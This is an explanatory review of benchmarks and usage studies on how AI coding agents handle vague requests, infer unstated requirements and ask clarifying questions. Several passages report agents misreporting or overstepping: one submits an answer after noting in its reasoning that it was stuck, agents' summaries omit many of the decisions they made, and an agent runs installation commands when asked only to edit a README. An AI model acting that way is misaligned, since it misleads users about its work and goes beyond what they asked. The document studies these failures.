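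The owner wanted one charge per order but believed that a timeout meant the payment had failed. A better module would check whether the order has already been charged and resend the payment only if it hasn't. An experienced engineer would probably suspect the problem, and the agent can confirm it from the logs. Unlike the robot making a sandwich for a child with an allergy, the agent doesn't need to ask anyone for the missing fact. The owner might even have given the wrong answer if asked whether the payments had failed.

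### Literal, partial and full instructions

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a collection of 64 tasks of this kind. Forty are software tasks and 24 are research tasks, such as designing a study of how some devices perform. Every task has five requirements that a program can check. The short request states none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can work out the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments. An AI system drafted each task, and human experts reviewed them all.

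The agents worked under three conditions. In the literal condition, the agent received the short request and was told to treat it as complete and infer nothing more. In the partial condition, it received the same request but was told to treat what the owner wrote as evidence and investigate the project. In the full condition, it received the same instructions as in the partial condition, but the request stated all five requirements. When the agent's work failed in the literal or partial condition, a simulated owner described one thing that had gone wrong, and the agent could try again, for up to four attempts in total.

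This table shows how often some of the models met all five requirements:

| Model | Literal, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, within four tries | Full, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
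| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

Treating the request as evidence helped a great deal. On the first try, the eight strongest models met 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points more of the requirements in the partial condition than in the literal one. But they completed entire tasks 53 to 67 percentage points less often than when the request stated everything.

As with the 20 open choices, a model can meet many requirements and still complete few tasks. In the partial condition, GPT-5.6-Sol met 48.8% of the requirements but met all five in only 10.9% of tasks. If it had met each requirement independently with a probability of 48.8%, it would have met all five in about 3% of tasks. The actual figure was higher presumably because some tasks were easier than others.

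The models were also bad at executing requests literally in the literal condition. The short requests stated about 14% of the requirements on average, but the eight strongest models met 26 to 50% of all the requirements even though they were told to infer nothing. Ordinary competent code may have met some requirements by accident. Either way, an executor that added nothing of its own would probably have done much worse, so the gain from treating the request as evidence understates how much the models contributed.

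The models did much better on software tasks than on research tasks. In the partial condition, GPT-5.6-Sol completed 17.5% of the software tasks on the first try and none of the research tasks. An agent that breaks an unstated rule in software can often see the fault when it runs the program. An experiment without a proper control still runs without errors, so the agent has to notice from the records that it needed one.

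### A nightly check for Marek

In one software task, an owner called Marek wants a program that runs every night and reports which services no longer match their approved settings. He explains that an earlier script once reported every service as changed because the machines had listed their settings in a different order. He also wants a list for the morning operator to work through and a compliance figure for the Monday review.

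His message states only one of the five requirements, that settings be compared correctly. It leaves out, for example, that a problem lasting several nights should stay on one line of the list instead of getting a new line every night. The agent can find this out from recordings of earlier runs, which show each problem's identification number and the date it first appeared.

GPT-5.6-Luna met all five requirements on its first try when the message stated them, but only one when given Marek's message alone. The simulated Marek complained first about duplicate entries, then about the wrong number of services, and then about deleted records that were still visible. Luna fixed each fault and met all five requirements on its fourth try. Kimi-K3 found two unstated requirements in the records and met three of the five on its first try. GPT-5.6-Sol met two on its first try and never met more. It fixed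 the fault Marek had described, but another fault caused by the same broken rule then appeared, and it later submitted unchanged work twice.

In the literal condition, Luna met none of the five requirements in any of its four tries. It failed even the stated one because it stored the raw settings instead of using the project's own function to put them into a standard form.

Across all the tasks, when the owner reported faults, the strongest models fixed 45% of them on the next try and another 15% on the one after, leaving 40% unfixed. When the request had stated the requirements behind those unfixed faults, the same models met 84% of them. The models could usually write the code but had trouble working out the rule from a complaint. In another task, the owner reports that a program stopped reading a response without releasing its connection. The rule also covers reads that fail and reads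 that somebody abandons halfway, so an agent that repairs only the reported case leaves the others broken.

### What went wrong in 100 failures

Liu and colleagues read the records of 100 failed attempts in the partial condition, drawn from all twelve models they tested, and assigned each failure a main cause.

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent used a rule of its own instead of the one the project documented | 25 |
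| A run showed the agent that a requirement was unmet, but it never fixed this | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have revealed the requirement | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent got stuck, for example by repeating the same action or running out of room for text | 24 |

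The first five causes account for 72 of the failures, and in most of these the agent had the evidence or could easily have got it. The payment example belongs in the fourth row if the agent reads the logs and retries the payment anyway. Many of the failures in the last row came from four small models that could hardly do the tasks.

*TestJack* (2026), a study of the tests in coding benchmarks, suggests why an agent might recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it. Training that rewards a model for passing tests doesn't reward behaviour that the tests don't check. The software that runs an agent also often includes an instruction to change as little as possible. It is unclear whether this explains the failures in TiGanEval, because the agents there were told to work out what the project needed.

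Making the agent plan first didn't help. Liu and colleagues required three models to investigate the project and write a plan before changing any files. Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 25.0% to 21.9%, while GPT-5.6-Luna's stayed at 3.1%. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

TiGanEval may be stricter than a real owner. Marek might well accept a program that met four of the five requirements. His task requires a problem that goes away and comes back to appear on a new line, but another owner might be happy for the old line to reopen. Reviewers checked that the project's evidence pointed to one correct behaviour, but no real owner judged the results. The simulated owner, another language model, was also more predictable than most people, because it reported one failure at a time and never added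 a request halfway through.

The researchers also chose what to leave out of the requests, and there is some evidence that the amount they left out was realistic. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) draws 163 tasks from problems reported in real software projects. On average, each report left implicit 4.53 requirements that were critical to the solution.

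### Leaving out the goal, the context or the restrictions

Results also depend on what kind of information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and each of the other six makes the goal, the context or the restrictions either ambiguous or absent. Five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, attempted the tasks in four agent programs, for 20,160 runs in all. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the work and respected every restriction in the complete version.

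| What the researchers changed | Finished the work | Finished it and respected the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is fairly easy to notice. In one task, the complete request asked for the number of lines in a file, and the version with no goal identified the file but not what to do with it. Some agents stopped to ask, but nobody answered, so their runs usually counted as unfinished. The 12.5% therefore includes sensible questions as well as bad guesses.

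The agents finished just as much work when the restrictions were missing, but every finished run broke one of the missing restrictions. In one scheduling task, the researchers removed the ban on using certain protected information.

The zero overstates the problem, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents tools that broke the rules, and the agents that didn't know the rules had no way of learning them. Ordinary work contains fewer such traps. But a user who checked only whether the job was done would have noticed nothing wrong, because these agents finished slightly more often than those that knew the rules.

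GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded most often with complete requests but ranked lowest of the five models on average when something was missing or ambiguous. A model's score on well-specified tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how well it handles vague requests.

### Freelance jobs without the client

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. They gave agents an incomplete request for each job, along with some of the client's materials. When the agents had no contact with the client, GPT-5.6-Luna completed 6% of the jobs and GLM-5.3-Flash 5%. With the full requirements, they completed 75% and 71%.

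Luna lost 69 points, compared with 58 in TiGanEval, while GLM-5.3-Flash lost about the same number in both. Some of the jobs probably failed because the missing requirements included how to start the software and the form its inputs and outputs should take. A program that handled these in a different but usable way could fail the automatic tests, even though a client might have accepted it.

Most of the models in this section are less capable than the current best. Richter and Papadakis used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither TiGanEval nor AM-Bench includes an OpenAI model newer than the GPT-5.6 models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but only after the agents had a chance to question a simulated client. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, at 67%.

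## Tests of whether models ask before they guess

In another part of the freelance experiment, Li and colleagues let the agents question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6-Luna then completed 49% of the jobs instead of 6%, and GLM-5.3-Flash 39% instead of 5%. Asking recovered 62% and 52%, respectively, of what the models had lost by not having the full requirements.

Those agents had instructions to ask about anything unclear. Several research groups have tested whether models notice missing information without such instructions.

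### When a question is worth asking

When a model asks a clarifying question, the user learns about an undecided choice before any code depends on it. For example, a user who requests the daily average and is asked "mean or median?" learns that "average" could mean either.

The question also costs something. It interrupts the user, and the work may have to wait for the answer. Suppose the model's guess has a chance p of being wrong, a wrong guess costs C, and a question costs c. If the user can answer correctly, asking is cheaper on average when

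p × C > c

Suppose a model's guess is right 95% of the time and a question takes one minute of the user's time. If a wrong guess takes an hour to find and fix, guessing wastes 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If a wrong guess takes ten minutes to find and fix, guessing wastes only half a minute on average, so the model should guess.

KnowNo, the method for robots, uses only p. Even p is hard for a model to estimate, because semantic collapse can make it miss the other readings of a request.

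### "The square of A + B"

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 419 problems from LiveCodeBench. Two doctoral students deleted one to three pieces of information from each problem and added nothing. For each deletion, they wrote a key question that would recover the missing information, and its answer.

One unclear request is to output "the square of A + B" for two positive integers A and B. If A is 2 and B is 3, the answer is 25 if you square the sum, but 7 if you square A and then add B. Most people would probably say 25 without noticing the second reading.

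The model had at most six turns, and at each one it had to either ask one question or submit its code. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each question with the key questions. If a question matched, the model being tested received the deleted information. Otherwise, it was told there was no ambiguity on that point.

The researchers scored the questions with the Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR), which is higher when the key questions come early:

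TKQR = (h₁/log₂ 2 + h₂/log₂ 3 + … + hₙ/log₂ (n + 1)) ÷ (1/log₂ 2 + 1/log₂ 3 + … + 1/log₂ (m + 1))

Here n is the number of questions the model asked, and m is the smaller of n and the number of key questions. The value of hᵢ is 1 if question i matches a key question that the model hadn't already asked, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a task has two key questions. A model asks an irrelevant question, then one of the key questions, and then writes the code. Its score is (0 + 0.63) ÷ (1 + 0.63), or 0.39. If the model asks the same two questions in the opposite order, its score is 1 ÷ 1.63, or 0.61.

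Under this formula, if the model asks one key question and stops, m is 1 and the score is a perfect 1, even though the model never asked the other key question. The number of questions the models asked is therefore also worth looking at.

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | Pass rate when it could ask | Pass rate with full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
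| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% | 47.5% |

The tasks had an average of 1.65 key questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per task, and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than enough questions, but many were about the wrong things. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reason at length before replying, it asked slightly fewer questions (0.24) and passed fewer tasks (34.3%).

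The last column can't cover all 419 tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of 419 comes to 50.0%. The figures fit the 80 fully specified problems that accompany the benchmark. The gap between the last two columns is therefore only a rough measure of how much the missing information lowered performance.

### Omissions that models notice

Fang and colleagues compared five models on this point. Three asked every time a rounding or precision rule was missing, and two-thirds of the time when a unit was missing. None of the five asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. Three never asked when the order of events was missing, such as whether several updates happen one by one or all at once. Some of these categories are probably very small, so the 100% rate for rounding and precision rules may come from only a few tasks.

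The pattern is still plausible. Programmers often have to ask how many decimal places someone wants, and a model that asked would have helped the students who got stuck on the grocery bill. A missing tie-breaking rule is easier to overlook because a program that sorts a list will put tied items in some order anyway.

Coding agents show a similar weakness in larger projects. According to *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation*, three agents were best at working out what the user wanted to achieve and how far the change should extend. One of them, Codex, covered only about 42% of the necessary points about how the code was organised and what the data meant.

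Models are much worse at asking the right questions when a problem has several omissions. In ClarifyCodeBench, the best model asked the key question 30% of the time when a problem had one deletion, but no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time when a problem had two.

Some of these failures to ask were reasonable. One problem starts with a stack of 100 cards and gives at most 100 commands, each of which adds a card or removes the top one. After the students deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card, a model wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed. But the remaining text specified 100 cards, and 100 commands can't remove more than that, so the model only needed to read the problem more carefully.

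Another problem is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with given letters. After the students deleted an example showing that ABC becomes ABCBA, a model produced ABCCBA, although the problem still included the word "shortest". Fang and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate the harm of not asking, so other tasks may have the same fault. The low question scores are partly due to questions that nobody needed to ask.

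### Models that ask only when told to

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real problem reports from Python projects. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary without details such as error messages. The researchers gave six models either the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and access to a simulated user who had read the full report.

When the instructions required the models to question the user, all six fixed more problems than they did from the summary alone. The largest improvement was 74%. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it had been with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B's was only 54%.

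The models almost never asked questions when they weren't told to. In a second test, the researchers mixed full reports with summaries and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. An ideal model would ask questions about every summary and none of the full reports.

| Model | Told it may ask: summaries with no question | Told it may ask: full reports with a question | Told asking is critical: summaries with no question | Told asking is critical: full reports with a question |
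|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of report apart, but it only made Llama ask about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These are old models, but the table shows why adding "ask me if anything is unclear" to a prompt is unreliable.

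Models can often think of good questions when they are clearly supposed to ask. In *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), models had to reply with questions to short programming requests that lacked a goal or a condition, or used a vague term. GPT5-Coder's first reply covered 87% of the key points. ClarifyCodeBench used different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that deciding whether to ask is harder for models than wording the question.

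### Gaps that appear halfway through the work

A person reading a request can't always tell what it leaves out. If somebody asks how many "quick pit stops" a database records, the reader may not notice the problem until they open the tables and find pit-stop times but no definition of quick.

*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around such gaps, half of them database queries and half changes to software projects. Each task has three to five gaps, for a total of 1,131. A necessary fact is missing in 42% of the gaps, the request is ambiguous in 36%, and two instructions conflict in 22%. The agent can send a question to a simulated person at any time. If the question is about one of the gaps, the person answers it, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

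This table shows how often an agent passed a task at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Database, everything stated | Database, agent must ask | Software, everything stated | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

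The agents failed so often partly because they had to resolve every gap in a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, if a task had four independent gaps, it would ask about all of them in only 14% of attempts.

Trinh and colleagues also selected tasks that models could almost never pass without asking. This excluded tasks in which a sensible guess would have worked, so the results show how well agents ask when they have to, but not how often real work requires asking.

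Gaps were much easier to find during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only about 11% when it had just the task description. Noticing a gap didn't always lead to a question. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

This seems to conflict with another result from the freelance jobs. When Li and colleagues let agents alternate between coding and asking, Luna completed 26% of the jobs, compared with 49% when it asked all its questions first, and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 13%, compared with 39%. The agents that alternated may have done worse because they confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. But the agents that asked first could still inspect the client's files before and between questions. The two results are compatible if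 an agent does best by exploring the material, asking about what it finds and only then writing code.

Stronger models also stopped asking too early. On average, the nine models in the freelance tests, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, got the client to fully explain only 34 to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models got about 3 to 6% of later questions about it wrong.

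### Ten words for 193 requirements

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies much vaguer requests. Its benchmark, ReqClarifyBench, has 341 tasks in which the model must plan a game, a small application or a website. The opening request is about ten words long, but the full description contains 193 separate requirements on average.

GPT-5.6-Sol simulated three kinds of user, based on records of real developers working with coding agents. The expert gave accurate, detailed answers, the vague requester answered in broad terms, and the mind changer revised the requirements along the way. The model being tested could ask questions for up to 20 rounds and then had to write a requirements document.

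The researchers gave a document 1 point for each requirement it covered, 0 for each it omitted and −1 for each it contradicted, and averaged the points. Asking questions raised the six models' average score from 0.21 to 0.49. The models that asked the most productive questions didn't always write the best documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro brought out at least one requirement with 33% of its questions, but its documents scored only 0.36. GPT-5.6-Sol did so with 20% of its questions, and its documents scored 0.73. GPT-5.6-Sol also wrote the best documents when the models asked nothing, so part of its score presumably came from good guesses.

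Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Sol write the software from the short request, from a document it had written without asking, or from a document it had written after asking. They scored the results with the methods of the three benchmarks that supplied the tasks:

| Software | Short request | Document without questions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
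| Small applications | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

The final software was clearly better when models asked questions. Writing down the requirements first also helped, even when nobody answered any questions, whereas compulsory planning had not helped in TiGanEval.

The reported gains from asking are probably too large, however. The simulated user answered from a full description that a model had reconstructed from the original benchmarks' materials, which could include tests and marking criteria. By asking this user questions, an agent could therefore learn something about how its work would be marked.

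### Questions whose answers change the program

A model can always think of something to ask. In *CONTRA* (2026), Fang, Li and colleagues, who also created ClarifyCodeBench, present a method that runs code to find the questions that matter. The model first lists as many questions as it can, with two plausible answers to each. It then removes questions that aren't about what the program should do, and those that the request already answers.

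CONTRA then tests each remaining question. For "the square of A + B", the question might be whether to square the whole sum or only A. The model writes three programs that square the sum and three that square only A, and runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs. With A = 2 and B = 3, the first three should print 25 and the others 7. CONTRA keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree on a result and the two groups' results differ. Requiring two programs to agree prevents a bug in a single program from making an unimportant question look important. A question about whether to store the sum in a variable would fail the test, because all six programs would print the same number.

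Finally, the model chooses the next question in light of the user's earlier answers, and asks no more than five.

With CONTRA, four models asked 38% of the key questions in ClarifyCodeBench, compared with 19% when the prompt simply told them to ask a question or write the code. Of all the questions they asked, the share that were key rose slightly, from 42% to 45%. GPT-5.5 went from asking 15% of the key questions to asking 37%.

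The code hardly improved. GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 64.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.1% to 57.3%. One likely reason is that a strong model can guess many of the deleted details in a short contest problem, just as most people would guess 25. Asking helped far more in the freelance jobs, where Luna had little chance of guessing what the client wanted.

### Training a model to ask

Training usually rewards a model for completing tasks, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-chosen question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, for the separate job of asking questions before a coding agent starts work. They rewarded each set of questions with the average of four scores:

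reward = ¼ × (new + varied + answerable + relevant)

The first three scores are the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer, the share that don't resemble other questions, and the share that the user could answer. The last score depends on how useful each kind of information is, which the researchers estimated by removing each kind from problem reports and recording whether the agent still succeeded. Removing error messages seemed to reduce success the most, although the ranking was statistically uncertain. A set of questions that did badly on one score got no credit for the later ones, so the model couldn't earn a reward by asking questions that were easy to answer because the report had already answered them.

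They tested it on 250 incomplete reports, with the same coding agent doing the work each time:

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three problems, so the two were effectively tied, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. About a quarter of its questions were about errors, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's.

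When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the problems, hardly more than with no questions. They concluded that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's prompt with useless text. That may be only part of the explanation, because the share of answerable questions differed little between the two versions (34% and 37%).

Trinh and colleagues trained another model on their own tasks, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions about the other kind, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of things to ask about.

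### Who ends up being precise

A fair objection to models that ask a lot is that if the model asks about every open choice, the user still has to specify everything, one answer at a time. With the expert in ReqClarifyBench, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped after two or three rounds, and 36% of its questions brought out a requirement. With the vague requester, it typically went on for 14 or 15 rounds, and only 8% of its questions brought one out. A real person would probably have given up, but the simulated requester never got tired, so these experiments don't measure how many questions people will tolerate.

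Still, answering a good question is easier than anticipating it. A model can also ask fewer questions by finding some answers itself. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 read the project's code before asking and needed about four questions per report, while Qwen 3 Coder asked about six and got roughly the same amount of information.

A model can also make the choices first and list them afterwards. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA that does this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In their demonstration, somebody asks for "Brotli decoding support", which handles a type of compression, in a Python library that fetches web pages. The agent adds it and reports that the work is finished. The list then shows five decisions, including one to tell websites that the library accepts every compression format its installed components can handle, rather than adding only Brotli. Writing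 the code took 40 seconds, and preparing the list took another 90.

They also tried the tool on 40 small tasks. It found 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account of its work. Without the tool, 3% of the decisions in the agent's final replies came with an explanation of what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen and what it could have done instead. With the tool, 46% did. The user still has to read the list of decisions, but can ignore any they don't care about, and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer before continuing.

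Neither questions nor lists help much if the user doesn't know the answer. Only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and CLARITI were about information that the full report included but the shortened one left out. Someone reporting a bug can usually copy an error message but can't describe the internal state of a program they didn't write. Users can also be confidently wrong, like the shop owner who believed every payment that timed out had failed.

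Rewording the question can sometimes solve this problem. A shopkeeper who has forgotten what a median is can't choose between "mean" and "median". But if daily sales were 1, 2 and 9, the model can ask whether a typical day should come out as 4 or 2, and the shopkeeper may well know which number they want.

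## Records of real use and developers' advice on prompting

Real users choose their own tasks, look at the work as it arrives and interrupt when they dislike it. Records of their sessions with coding agents show what people type and what they have to add later, but not how a better first request would have turned out.

### What developers type

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. More than two-thirds of the sessions used Claude Code.

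A model sorted the 229,000 messages by purpose and classed only 12% as requests for new code. Another 18% asked about existing code, 13% were about recording and merging changes to a project, and 12% asked for help with a fault. Nearly a third fitted no category. The model saw each message without the conversation around it, and a message such as "do the second one" means little by itself. Miller's students also relied on context.

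The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who kept the same goal and made precise corrections to how the agent pursued it. Others made vague requests or changed their goal halfway. Expert nitpickers were still the largest group, at 37%, in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code that the developer saved. Many people who leave nearly all the coding to an agent evidently still care about the details.

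In Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of turns and interrupted it in 4 to 5%. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. The 46% is approximate, because the model that labelled the objections agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 test messages. The figure also doesn't measure how many requests were unclear. One user asked for an update to a README file, which introduces a project to newcomers, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and resent the same request word for word. Another user first wanted to hide a command and later decided to delete it, a change that no first instruction could have covered.

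Claude Code can show users a plan before it changes any files, and users were especially likely to step in when they saw one. Presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 15% of the turns that users interrupted. A plan lets users see some of the agent's choices while they are still easy to change.

### What the first message leaves out

Liu and colleagues, who built TiGanEval, also had people read 100 SWE-chat sessions, which averaged 17 user messages. In 56 of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary, such as part of the task's scope or how to check the result.

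The readers then judged whether the agent could have inferred each useful requirement before the user mentioned it, and thought it could in 52% of cases. In the other 48%, even an agent that made perfect use of the evidence would have had to ask or guess.

For the 52% figure, the readers considered everything visible by the time the user spoke, including the results of the agent's own work, so it is not the share of requirements that an agent could have worked out at the start. For example, if a new page crashes when the agent runs it and the user writes "fix the crash", that requirement counts as inferable because the agent could have read its own results, although nobody could have inferred it from the first message. Requirements also tend to look more obvious afterwards than they did at the time.

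A developer who expects to see some work within a minute may sensibly send an incomplete first message of one sentence and add the rest after seeing the result. This only works for faults that the developer notices. A missing requirement that nobody noticed probably never came up in the session, so 56% may well be too low. The records also lack sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent had written.

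### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic presented the exact rates in a chart. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

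Claude stopped for various reasons, and many had little to do with unclear requests:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first and third reasons, which involve a choice the user had left open, account for 48% of stops. If the same proportions held on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped because of such a choice in about 8% of turns on those tasks.

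Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. A question from Claude might have prevented some of these. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

These rates look higher than the benchmark results, in which models rarely asked unless told to, but the two measure different things. A session has several turns. If Claude has a 16.4% chance of asking in each of four turns, independently, the chance that it asks at least once is

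1 − 0.836⁴ ≈ 51%

The benchmarks mostly counted questions per task. Claude Code also has features that encourage it to consult the user, such as its planning mode, and a real person can reply. Most importantly, researchers who delete information from a task know that something is missing, but nobody knows how many of these real turns needed a question. Claude may have asked too rarely or too often, and Anthropic warns that some of its questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

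Baumann and colleagues found a much lower rate. In their sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which surprised them. The rates differ partly because the 16.4% figure applies only to the most complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues also appear to have counted only uses of a built-in tool for asking questions, in which case a question typed at the end of an ordinary reply would not count. Their users, who were early adopters of a new logging tool, may have needed fewer questions than most.

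New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to let the agent choose and then step in when they dislike the choice.

### Who decides and who succeeds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to classify the session as one of nine kinds of work, such as building something new, fixing something broken or analysing data. Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

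A model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what to do and what counts as done. They made about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. This division is close to Pruett's advice to be precise about the outcome and flexible about how to reach it.

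However, a decision about execution can change the outcome. In Jackson's program, for example, whether friendship runs one way or both ways could be mistaken for a coding detail. The list also includes only decisions that a model could find in the transcript, so it may miss some of the unstated assumptions that matter most.

To compare users, Anthropic had the model rate each person's expertise at their specific task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would rate as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert by specifying exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and catching the case the script mishandled.

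A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes that matched the task. The comparisons are between sessions that match in kind, value, month and subject, and in the user's broad occupation group.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
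| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The verified rates are low partly because many sessions contain no hard evidence either way. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems enough for most purposes.

Occupation made less difference. People in software-related occupations reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, and everyone else did in 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. People outside software may have attempted easier programs, and Anthropic could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions. Still, the small gap suggests that people no longer need much programming training to get a working program.

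The accountant in Anthropic's example succeeds by being precise about accounting, so the example doesn't show that training in precise instruction is unnecessary. Someone who can't write a loop can still know which transactions a script must reject. On this reading, people need to know less about the machine's language than before, but about as much about what they want.

The study can't show that precision itself causes success, because its expertise rating is based on three signals: how precise the user's directions are, which checks the user requests, and whether corrections come mostly from the user or from Claude. Someone who knows the subject well probably rates high on all three, and the study doesn't separate them.

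The second signal can also affect the measure of success. If a user asks Claude to run tests and the tests pass, the request raises the expertise rating and the result provides the hard evidence needed for verified success. This could widen the gap in verified success even if both groups got equally good programs. It can't explain as much of the gap in partial success, which requires no such evidence, but the same model judged both partial success and expertise from the same transcripts. Experiments that add or remove information while keeping the task the same provide better evidence about cause.

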